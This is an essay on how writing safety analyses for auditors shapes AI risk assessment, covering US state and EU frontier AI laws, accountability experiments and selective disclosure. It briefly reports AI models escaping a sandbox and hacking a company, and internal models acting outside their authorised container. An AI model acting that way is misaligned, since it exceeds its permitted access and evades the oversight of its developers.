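# How writing safety analyses for auditors affects the quality of AI risk assessment

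## What does it mean to write a safety analysis for an auditor?

A safety analysis is a reasoned account of how an AI system could cause serious harm, how likely that is and what prevents it. AI companies write these analyses, which also cover security, partly to decide whether to release a new model and with what safeguards. Outsiders read them too. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules under which the same analysis can serve as regulatory evidence, meaning a document that shows an authority, an auditor or a court that the company has met a duty. An auditor here is an outside party that checks a company's claims or practices against a standard. An outside reviewer is an independent group that comments on the company's analysis without certifying anything. Such readers may make the analysis more rigorous or turn it into reassurance, and there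 is evidence for both.

Suppose a company has published a rule that any model scoring 60% or more on a certain test gets extra safeguards before release. The test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. It consists of 100 laboratory problems like those a person making a biological weapon might run into. The company's new model, due to launch in nine days, solves 56. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 46 to 66, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. The team's last round of elicitation (trying to bring out the most a model can do in a test) added four points, and nobody knows how much another round would add.

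Someone now has to write the paragraph that the release committee will use to choose between shipping, adding safeguards and paying for another week of tests. Months later, an outsider will use the same paragraph to judge whether the company followed its rule. "The model did not reach our threshold" is true, and it would probably satisfy a reader who is only checking the rule. The committee needs a fuller version that gives the score and its uncertainty interval and says that elicitation was unfinished. But a hostile lawyer would quote that version if the model later helped someone do harm.

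### The documents

A paragraph like that can end up in several kinds of document. Companies use the names loosely, but the purposes differ.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Safety and policy staff, with approval from the company's leaders | Employees, regulators, the public | Which test results will call for which safeguards |
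| Model card: a short standard document on a model's intended use, tests and limits | The team that built the model | Developers and customers | Whether the model suits a given use |
| System card: a longer report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, published with its release | Evaluation and safety teams | Customers, researchers, journalists, regulators | Whether to release the model, and how |
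| Risk report: a periodic argument about how large the risk from a company's models is, including models it uses only internally | Safety staff | Company leaders, outside reviewers, the public | Whether to carry on as at present |
| Safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting | The developer or operator | A regulator, or whoever approves the use inside the company | Whether to permit that use |

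In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and reports its intended uses and its performance across different conditions and groups of people. They intended it for people choosing a model, as well as for policymakers and people whom a model might affect.

A safety case is more demanding than a model card because its author has to draw a conclusion from the results, while a model card's author can report them without saying what they imply. The author of a safety case puts a claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom, so that a reader can challenge any step. In the invented example, the top claim might be that public release does not materially raise the risk of a biological attack. The author could support this by arguing that the model is unable to help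 enough, or that safeguards stop it from helping. A score of 56 makes the first argument hard to defend, so the case would depend mostly on the safeguards.

A company can use a model for its own research for months before releasing it. Risk reports exist largely because a system card published at launch comes too late to inform that use.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that documents like these also state, for each evaluation, who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the result. They argue that even a technically sound test can mislead if a company reports it selectively, and that companies have strong incentives to do so. Most of the 20 evaluation reports they examined left out important parts of this information.

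### The legal duties

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the act places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or a model evading control.

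Such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow the framework. A system card or model card that contains this information meets the requirement. Many companies already published system cards, so the act in effect gave an existing document a legal function. For models in internal use, the company must send a summary of any risk assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

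Under the act, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer that breaks its own framework also violates the act. The sentence "The model did not reach our threshold" would probably comply, because it is true and the act requires summaries, not the underlying data. The Attorney General might still argue that leaving out the interval made it misleading.

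The Attorney General is also the only official who can sue for the penalty, which the act caps at $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the cap is 0.005% of that revenue.

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the event below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which helps to explain the state's view. OpenAI disclosed the event anyway. It had opposed the law, but in August it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California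 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 while objecting that the bill was not specific enough. In March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law and take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state Department of Financial Services' broad powers to make and enforce rules, which could in time make New York's demands more detailed than California's. The amendments also cut the penalties in the original act by nine-tenths, so that the state can seek up to $1 million when a company first breaks the law and up to $3 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

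Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first of the three laws to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the start date for disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection, and January 1, 2028 for the framework and the annual audit. The first compulsory audit reports under a state frontier law are therefore more than a year away. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. A redacted version of the full report goes to the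 state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

California has since begun to build a supply of auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. By September 30, 2026, when Newsom finished deciding on the year's bills, he had signed two on auditing. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme of what the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of the largest companies. OpenAI supports parts of it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). A federal law could also displace the state ones, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

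The AI Act imposes this duty in the European Union, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers one way to meet it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company may show compliance by other means. A company that signs gives the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The report explains how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its main reader is therefore a regulator who can ask follow-up questions, while California's transparency report goes to the public. CSET, a research centre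 at Georgetown University, judged the chapter's standard to be far beyond industry practice at the time.

The Code also affects who writes the analysis. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 requires a company to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. Owning a risk is therefore a separate job from providing assurance about its management. The study's recommendations include a detailed checklist, which will help companies comply but will also show them how to do so on paper with the least effort.

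European enforcement has only recently begun. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, inferred that the Office now expects their documentation to be ready (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman called the act "fully enforced" and mentioned recalls of models as a last resort, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen,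 2026). Days before the powers took effect, the unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Trust but verify

All of these regimes deliberately leave the company to write the first draft of the evidence about itself. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models, and convened a group of experts. Their 2025 report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around that advice. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 described it as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to hold developers to account.

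*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Policymakers face what the report calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to check. Each round of disclosure is supposed to make the next law better informed. The report has close ties to both sides, since one of its writers now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' filings. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly argues that compulsory transparency is the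 right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers, requires incident reports and punishes misleading statements, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine the tests behind a summary. A company must report how far outside evaluators took part, but on its face the text allows the answer "not at all". The Illinois audit fills some of this gap. How much depends on what the auditor checks, which interpreters of the law describe differently. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes an audit of whether companies comply with their own standards. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the auditor must assess internal controls and compliance with the act, and Crowell & Moring describe an examination of the risks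 and safeguards themselves. On the narrow reading, an auditor in the invented case would confirm that 56 is less than 60 and would have no reason to ask whether 60 was a sensible limit.

### Sharpening or reassurance

Two hypotheses about the effect of outside readers follow from all this.

The sharpening hypothesis is that authors think better when they expect an outside reader. An author who knows that a competent stranger will read her analysis, and who can't tell which conclusion the stranger would like, looks for objections in advance. She reruns the elicitation because the auditor is bound to ask where the score levelled off. Some of the effect would have more mundane causes. A legal deadline means that the analysis exists before the launch, a senior person has to sign it, and a careless sentence can cost money. On this view the release committee also benefits, because without the outside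 reader the team might have just sent a message saying "close, but under".

The reassurance hypothesis assumes that the author of a safety analysis knows the company wants to launch. A written doubt is evidence that the company knew of a risk, so the author chooses true statements that close off questions, a lawyer cuts any doubts that remain, and the team learns to raise half-formed worries only in conversation. The team also shifts its effort towards what the auditor will check. The committee then decides on the basis of a meeting, and the document played no part in the decision it records. SB 53 may add to the pressure to be vague, because a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, and a numerical limit is easier to break than a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

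Sharpening and reassurance can happen in the same document. An author might gather much better evidence for the claims that remain while quietly dropping those that are hard to support, and a reader would see only the improvement. If sharpening dominates, the changes between an early draft and the final text should make a model look worse about as often as they make it look better. If reassurance dominates, most changes should make the model look better, and internal messages should contain doubts that the published version lacks. Outsiders rarely see the drafts or the messages, which is one reason the question of which effect dominates is still open.

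### Five tests of quality

To judge whether readers improve or spoil an analysis, we need a measure of quality that isn't just compliance or completeness of reporting. Staufer and colleagues scored evaluation reports only on thoroughness, so a report would earn full marks for the review item if it said that nobody had reviewed the evaluation and justified this. That is a sensible way to grade disclosure, but full marks wouldn't mean that anyone had reviewed the evaluation.

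The first test of a safety analysis is whether it covers the hazards that matter. An excellent paragraph on biology doesn't help if the real danger is that the model breaks out of its test environment. Whether an analysis covers the right hazards is hard to judge at publication, and the best evidence usually comes later, from incidents or from outsiders who find what was missed.

The auditor next checks whether the evidence supports the claims. The 100 laboratory problems support a claim about laboratory problems, but the separate claim that they stand in for weapon-making needs its own evidence.

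Analysts should also state uncertainty in a form that a decision-maker can use, by specifying what would change the conclusion. For example, they might write, "Another round of elicitation could take the score past the threshold." A general caveat such as "These results are subject to limitations" is not enough.

The fourth test is whether the conclusion could have come out unfavourable. The likelihood ratio makes this precise by dividing the probability of the evidence if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a reader thinks it 80% likely that a model is acceptably safe, and a company's process yields a favourable report for 95% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a favourable report raises the reader's estimate from 80% to 81%. If the process passed only 20% of unsafe models, the ratio would be 4.75 and a favourable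 report would raise the estimate to 95%, even if its wording were identical.

Last, did the analysis change a decision, for example by delaying a launch, adding a safeguard or adding a week of tests? SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the transparency report does not have to say whether the review changed anything. A sound analysis may change nothing because the model was fine all along. But if a company's analyses have never changed a launch, outsiders have little reason to think that anyone there relies on them.

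## How does expecting to be judged change the way people reason?

The sharpening hypothesis is partly a psychological claim that people think better when they expect to defend their conclusions to a stranger. Psychologists call this expectation accountability and have run experiments on it since the 1970s. It improved reasoning in some experiments and worsened it in others. Much depends on what people know about their audience and whether they have already taken a position.

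Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, varied both of these in an experiment with 325 people. They asked about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. One group heard that its answers would be anonymous. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this partner's views, while others heard that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. The experimenters also had some people spend five minutes writing down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, while the rest marked their position first. In both orders, those expecting the conversation knew about it from the start.

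Two coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which is roughly how many sides of an issue a person sees and how well she relates them. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Someone who thought that some crimes deserve it but worried about executing the innocent scored 3, and a person who worked out when it might be justified scored 5. These were the averages:

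| | No audience | Partner's views unknown | Liberal partner | Conservative partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts written before taking a position | 1.56 | 2.05 | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| Thoughts written after taking a position | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.47 |

People scored highest when they had not yet taken a position and did not know what their partner thought. They could not match their answer to their partner's view, so they tried to anticipate objections from either side, which Tetlock and colleagues call preemptive self-criticism.

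People who knew their partner's views tended to conform to them. On a scale where 7 is the most liberal position, those who wrote their thoughts first averaged 5.49 when their partner was liberal, 4.37 when their partner was conservative, and 4.80 when they had no audience. This was probably more than politeness, because the shift was clear only among people who had had time to think before answering, and it shrank when the researchers adjusted for the thoughts they had written down. Some of them seem to have persuaded themselves, and an author who does that may not notice her reader's influence.

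People who expected a listener and had already marked a position mostly defended it. Whatever they knew about that listener, their thoughts were simpler than those of people who didn't expect one. Marking a position first made almost no difference when people expected no listener. Critics of safety cases worry about a similar problem, which they call confirmation bias.

Integrative complexity measures balance, and a balanced view can be wrong. The question of capital punishment also has no correct answer to check people against. Even the best group averaged only 2.05, so most of its members still fell short of setting out two sides of an issue. But other experiments did have right answers. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), a companion paper, describes earlier studies in which accountable people predicted more accurately, and with more realistic confidence, how others had answered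 a personality test. It also describes accountable people no longer clinging to their first impressions of a legal case.

### When accountability helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed studies of when accountability weakens a bias, has no effect or makes the bias worse. Accountability improves reasoning only under narrow conditions. People need to learn, before they make up their minds, that they will have to answer to someone. They should not know what that audience thinks, and they should believe that it is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock described most of these conditions in a 2017 interview with Julie Beck, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, and added that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

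Legitimacy matters because people who resent an inspection may become more stubborn or stop trying. In *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016) describe a boomerang effect in which people react against rules they consider illegitimate. An AI safety team that thinks its auditor doesn't understand language models might react the same way.

Accountability has little effect when people lack something other than effort. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) makes this point about intelligence analysts who must judge whether a country is building nuclear weapons. If the pressure to be right doesn't improve the analysts' methods or information, it can only lead them to trade missed weapons programmes for false alarms, or the reverse, depending on which mistake they fear more. Similarly, the team with the score of 56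 can't learn how much another round of elicitation would add by worrying about an auditor, although the worry might persuade it to run one.

Reasoning gets worse when people are accountable for something they can no longer change, or when the easiest answer to justify is a bad one. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw on managers who had backed a failing policy. Managers with insecure jobs who had to answer to a sceptical board were the most likely to put more money into it. A sceptical audience therefore does not always make people self-critical, at least once the money is spent.

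### Answering for a process or for an outcome

An organisation can hold people to account for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it turned out to be right (outcome accountability). Laboratory evidence long favoured process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which people who had to explain their methods gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less inclined to keep spending money on failing projects. One explanation is that outcome accountability puts people under stress without giving them guidance on how to do better.

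Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to organisations. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability did not know what their evaluators considered a good process, so they looked for methods that almost anyone would accept. Employees usually do know, because their organisation has a manual, and they can satisfy an evaluator by following it even where it is poor. Patil and colleagues also suspect that the experimenters treated people under process accountability differently from those under outcome accountability. They typically interviewed the first group about their methods, which suggests respect, while some people in the second group just got a bonus if they were right.

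The laws on frontier AI mostly hold companies accountable for their process, since they require a company to publish a framework and follow it. The company knows this standard especially well because it wrote it. If Patil and colleagues are right, process accountability is likely to produce conformity in this setting.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest direct comparison, a ten-month forecasting tournament. Its 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. The researchers gave everyone in the main comparison the same training, then randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their process or both equally. Half of the process score was based on how often forecasters did things that had correlated with accuracy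 in earlier years, such as including links in their written justifications. The other half was based on fellow forecasters' ratings of how useful those justifications were.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The averaged forecasts of the outcome group scored 0.277, those of the mixed group 0.297 and those of the process group 0.330. A forecaster who gave 59% to the right answer on every two-way question would score 0.330, and one who gave it 63% would score 0.277. The gap is modest, but it runs against the older laboratory results, and it grew over time. A separate group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.411, but that comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the group differently and gave it no feedback.

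However, the process group's written justifications did more to improve readers' forecasts, presumably because its members had to make their reasoning clear to others. A safety analysis exists largely to inform other people's decisions, so helping readers judge well may matter more than the author's own accuracy. A company might reasonably accept slightly worse private estimates from its analysts in return for reasoning that its release committee can check.

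Pure outcome accountability would be hard to apply to AI risk. Catastrophes are rare, so an overconfident company can look right for years. Tetlock and Mellers also point out that a sound warning can appear mistaken because someone acted on it. If the company adds safeguards because of the score of 56 and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards were necessary. Smaller claims are easier to check. The team could estimate the probability that the score will pass 60 after another week of elicitation, then do that work and check the result. However, people can raise their average accuracy by choosing easy questions.

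### Irrelevant information and long documents

An accountable person tries to use all the evidence, which is a mistake if much of it is irrelevant. To test this, Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grade average from a short description. Some read only that the student, Robert, studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read things that at least 80% of a separate group had judged useless for the prediction, such as that he was cheerful or played tennis three or four times a month. Half of the participants expected a taped interview about how they had formed their impressions.

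Berkeley's average grade was about 3.0. Among people who expected no interview, predictions of Robert's grade differed from that average by 0.575 when they knew only his study hours, and by 0.315 when they had also read the irrelevant facts. The irrelevant facts reduced the effect of the useful one by 45%, a reduction psychologists call the dilution effect. Among people who expected an interview, the difference fell from 0.62 to 0.11, a reduction of 82%. These people worked hard to find meaning in the irrelevant facts, and one decided that Robert's cheerfulness showed he was superficial, and so a worse student. A second scenario, about whether a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser, gave much the same pattern.

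Caution alone doesn't explain these results. Accountable people did not make more moderate predictions when they had only the study hours, and when Tetlock and Boettger gave them additional relevant evidence, their predictions became more extreme than other people's. They took more notice of all the information they were given but were no better at telling which of it was relevant.

The same effect may occur in very long safety documents, although Robert's description ran to only a few lines and applying the result to hundreds of pages is conjecture. Suppose that the score of 56 appears in a 200-page system card, between a chapter on the model's politeness and a record of the hours staff spent on testing. The score, with an interval that reaches 66, is a reason for concern. But a conscientious reader who has to justify her verdict may give weight to the surrounding pages and conclude that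 the model is about as safe as any other. The card's author has a motive to include those pages, because an auditor is more likely to fault her for leaving something out than for including too much.

One could argue that dilution isn't an error, because people in ordinary conversation assume that what they hear is relevant, and Robert's tennis might seem to matter simply because someone mentioned it. Tetlock and Boettger did, however, warn their participants that the information might be useless. The assumption of relevance probably makes dilution worse in documents, since the reader of a system card has good reason to think that the company included each chapter for a purpose. Length itself isn't the problem, because an extra page on elicitation would help a reader who could find it.

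Dilution affects auditors too. *Mitigating the dilution effect in auditors' judgments using a frequency response mode* (Eilifsen and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier work in which auditors' estimates of fraud risk became less extreme when irrelevant evidence was presented alongside relevant evidence. It is less certain that accountability strengthens the effect in professionals. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, 2006) reports an experiment with internal auditors in which accountability affected how often dilution occurred and how large it was. Two 1997 studies of auditors, by Hoffman and Patton and by Glover, had found no link.

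### From students to professionals

Much of this research used students, who had a few minutes for the task and little at stake. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, instead studied staff from several advertising agencies. They first judged 12 advertisements privately. Then they saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one, and some of them expected to have to justify their predictions. Accountability made account managers and researchers rely more on the data, but made creative staff rely on it less. Each group moved towards the style of reasoning that its own supervisors and colleagues respected. An AI company has similar divisions. If Brown's result carries over, the prospect of an audit could lead evaluation staff to rely more on test scores and policy staff to rely more on the wording of the framework, which might make it harder for them to agree.

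Two of Brown's other findings differ from the student results. When accountable professionals saw uninformative research, they relied more on their own judgment, so they discounted useless evidence better than Tetlock and Boettger's undergraduates did. They also became more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate, whereas accountable students had become less confident. The rise in confidence is the more worrying result for a safety analysis, because readers may have to judge the analysis mostly by its author's confidence.

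Later work with professionals is more encouraging. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, reports an experiment, modelled on a classic study, in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' decision-making in several respects, including how accurately they remembered the evidence, and the regulators did not give undue weight to what they read last. *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments* reports that auditors who liked a client's managers thought fraud less likely, and that accountability changed this tendency only in experienced auditors. Both studies suggest that results from students can overstate or understate the effect of accountability on professionals.

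*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) collects 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. The most common finding was that accountable people took longer to decide. This modestly supports the sharpening hypothesis, since people who work slowly are often being careful, but they can also use the extra time to prepare a defence.

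Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from schools. Gill and colleagues note that behavioural experiments found few benefits from holding people accountable for outcomes, yet most field studies of high-stakes testing suggest gains in at least some schools, grades and subjects. Many schools also cut back on subjects that the tests did not cover, and a few teachers cheated. If AI companies respond as schools did, compulsory audits would improve the parts of the safety analysis that auditors examine, possibly at the expense of the rest.

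Tetlock himself is wary of such extrapolation. He told Beck that there is a big gap between the laboratory and the world, where people under scrutiny try to influence their audience and are often very good at it.

### One test result, four settings

Nobody has run these experiments inside an AI company, so what follows is inference. The example is again the model that solved 56 of 100 problems, with an uncertainty interval of 46 to 66 and a threshold of 60. The last round of elicitation added four points. An author might write up this result before or after the company decides to release the model. Her reader might be someone whose opinions she cannot guess, or someone known to check only whether the company followed its own rule. The sentences below are invented to show how these conditions might affect her writing, based on the 1989 experiment.

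| | Reader with unknown views | Reader known to check only the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | "The model scored 56, but the true figure could be above 60. Elicitation was still adding points when we stopped." | "The model scored 56, which is below our threshold of 60." |
| After the decision | "The model did not reach our threshold. Elicitation was thorough, and the last round added only four points." | "The model scored 56, below our threshold, and we followed each step of our framework." |

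Everything in the table is consistent with the test, and the same four points appear twice. The author uses them as a reason to keep testing before the decision and as evidence that testing had gone far enough after it. She can make that switch without being dishonest if she is looking for reasons why the decision was sound.

Conformity can also work against the launch. If the author knew that her reader thought all such models were too dangerous to release, she would probably stress the 66, and her reasoning might be no better.

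A system card published on launch day most resembles the bottom right cell, because the company has already decided to release the model and knows which test a regulator will apply, having set the threshold itself. The card also partly resembles the bottom left cell, because its other readers, such as academics and journalists, are harder to predict and may object to anything. In the experiment, whether people knew their partner's views made little difference once they had taken a position. Their thoughts scored 1.39 when the partner's views were unknown and 1.32 or 1.47 when they were known, all below the 1.64 for people with no audience.

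When the author did her thinking matters more than when the report was published. SB 53 requires the public report only by the time of release, so a company can write it after deciding to release the model, but a good team may have drafted the important paragraphs weeks earlier, while the decision was still open. A launch-day card that reproduces those drafts belongs in the top row. But a company can be committed long before the formal decision. Participants in the 1989 experiment committed themselves by marking a scale and, if they were accountable, signing their names. A team nine days from a planned launch has spent months on the model and may have promised it to customers. Even an author who writes before the release committee meets may therefore already be defending a position.

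## What do authors leave out, and how should a reader allow for it?

An author who has already taken a position can defend it by choosing which true statements to include. A reader outside the company sees only the finished report and has to decide how much to trust a favourable one.

Suppose that 10% of models pose a high risk, and that a company reports "low risk" for 95% of the models that really are low risk. How much a reader learns from that report depends on how often the company also reports "low risk" for a high-risk model. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are low risk, and 855 of those get a "low risk" report. If 30 of the 100 high-risk models also get one, a model with a "low risk" report has a 30 in 885 chance of being high risk, or about 3.4%. If 90 of them do, the chance is 90 in 945, or about 9.5%, and the reader has learned almost nothing, because the chance was 10% before the report.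 A low-risk model is about 3.2 times as likely as a high-risk one to get a "low risk" report in the first case, and about 1.06 times as likely in the second.

The reader has to estimate the 30% or the 90% from what she knows about how the company produces its reports, such as whether it has ever published an unfavourable one.

Selective reporting can make a good test almost worthless. If 95% of low-risk models and 30% of high-risk ones pass a test, a reader who puts the chance that a model is high-risk at 10% should lower it to 3.4% when the model passes. But if the company ran ten such tests and reported only one that the model passed, the reader should lower it only to 9.7%. This is because a high-risk model has a 97% chance of passing at least one of the ten, assuming the results are independent. Results for the same model are usually correlated, which weakens the effect, and few companies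 would hide nine failures. But a team can easily score the answers in several ways, look at the results, and then report the scoring method that seems most reasonable.

### Silence as evidence

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately explained why leaving things out should not fool a sceptical reader. Suppose five companies have run the same dangerous-capability evaluation and their models scored 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, where a lower score is more reassuring. The reader knows these five scores but not which company got which. If every company stays silent, she assumes that each scored the average, 40. The companies with 20 and 30 therefore gain by publishing. The average among the silent companies is now 50, so the company with 40 publishes too. That leaves an average of 55, so the company with 50 publishes. Only one company is still silent, and the reader can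 work out that it scored 60.

Economists call this process unravelling, and it depends on strong assumptions. Companies must be unable to lie, and publishing must cost them nothing. The reader must know which results count as good news, know that the company has a result to publish, and assume the worst if it stays silent.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements helps with the first assumption, but the others are harder to meet. A detailed account of a test can help an attacker or a competitor, so even a company with a good result has a legitimate reason to withhold it. Outsiders also often don't know which tests a company has run. If a team runs another week of elicitation, dislikes the result and leaves it out, its report may look the same as if the team had never done the extra work.

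Honest reasons for leaving out results make dishonest omissions harder to detect. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a model's score had levelled off when elicitation stopped and that it was still rising. If companies publish a graph of the scores 80% of the time when they have levelled off and 20% of the time when they are rising, a report without a graph makes a rising score 80% likely. But if secrecy or lack of time raises the share of levelled-off scores published without a graph from 20% to 60%, that probability falls to 57%. A duty to disclose results can even reward a company for not testing, unless the rules also specify which tests to run.

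A letter from Greg Casar, a US congressman, to Anthropic's chief executive shows how hard it can be to interpret an omission. Casar (2026) had asked about three security incidents involving the company's models, and he complained that the reply did not say how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised container. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, he should assume the number is embarrassingly large. But he also noted that the earliest of the three incidents went undetected for roughly three months, so Anthropic may not have had a reliable count. The company had also assured him that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour, but Casar replied that nobody outside could evaluate this while Anthropic withheld the logs.

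Readers also tend to be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

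Readers of AI risk reports seldom get that kind of feedback. Someone who trusts an incomplete report discovers the mistake only if something goes wrong and becomes public. A regulator who reads these reports professionally may be warier than a player in a laboratory game, but she still has few chances to learn from her mistakes. The senders' accuracy also suggests that authors can sense how much a particular audience will let them omit. A regulator known to treat gaps as bad news might therefore get fuller reports without new legal powers.

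A VoxEU column recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence", or what an omission may mean. One way is to give every report the same headings, because readers notice an empty section more easily than a missing paragraph. The audit cards that Staufer and colleagues proposed would do this for evaluations.

### Words to avoid

Companies also leave things out because a written doubt can make them lose a lawsuit. General Motors (GM) left an unusually clear record of how it taught engineers to do this. Ignition switches in some of its cars could slip out of the "run" position, cutting the power and sometimes disabling the airbags. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a 2014 agreement between GM and the US road safety regulator, records GM's admission that it did not report the defect within the five working days the law allows. GM agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum for a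 related series of violations. The recall covered about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States.

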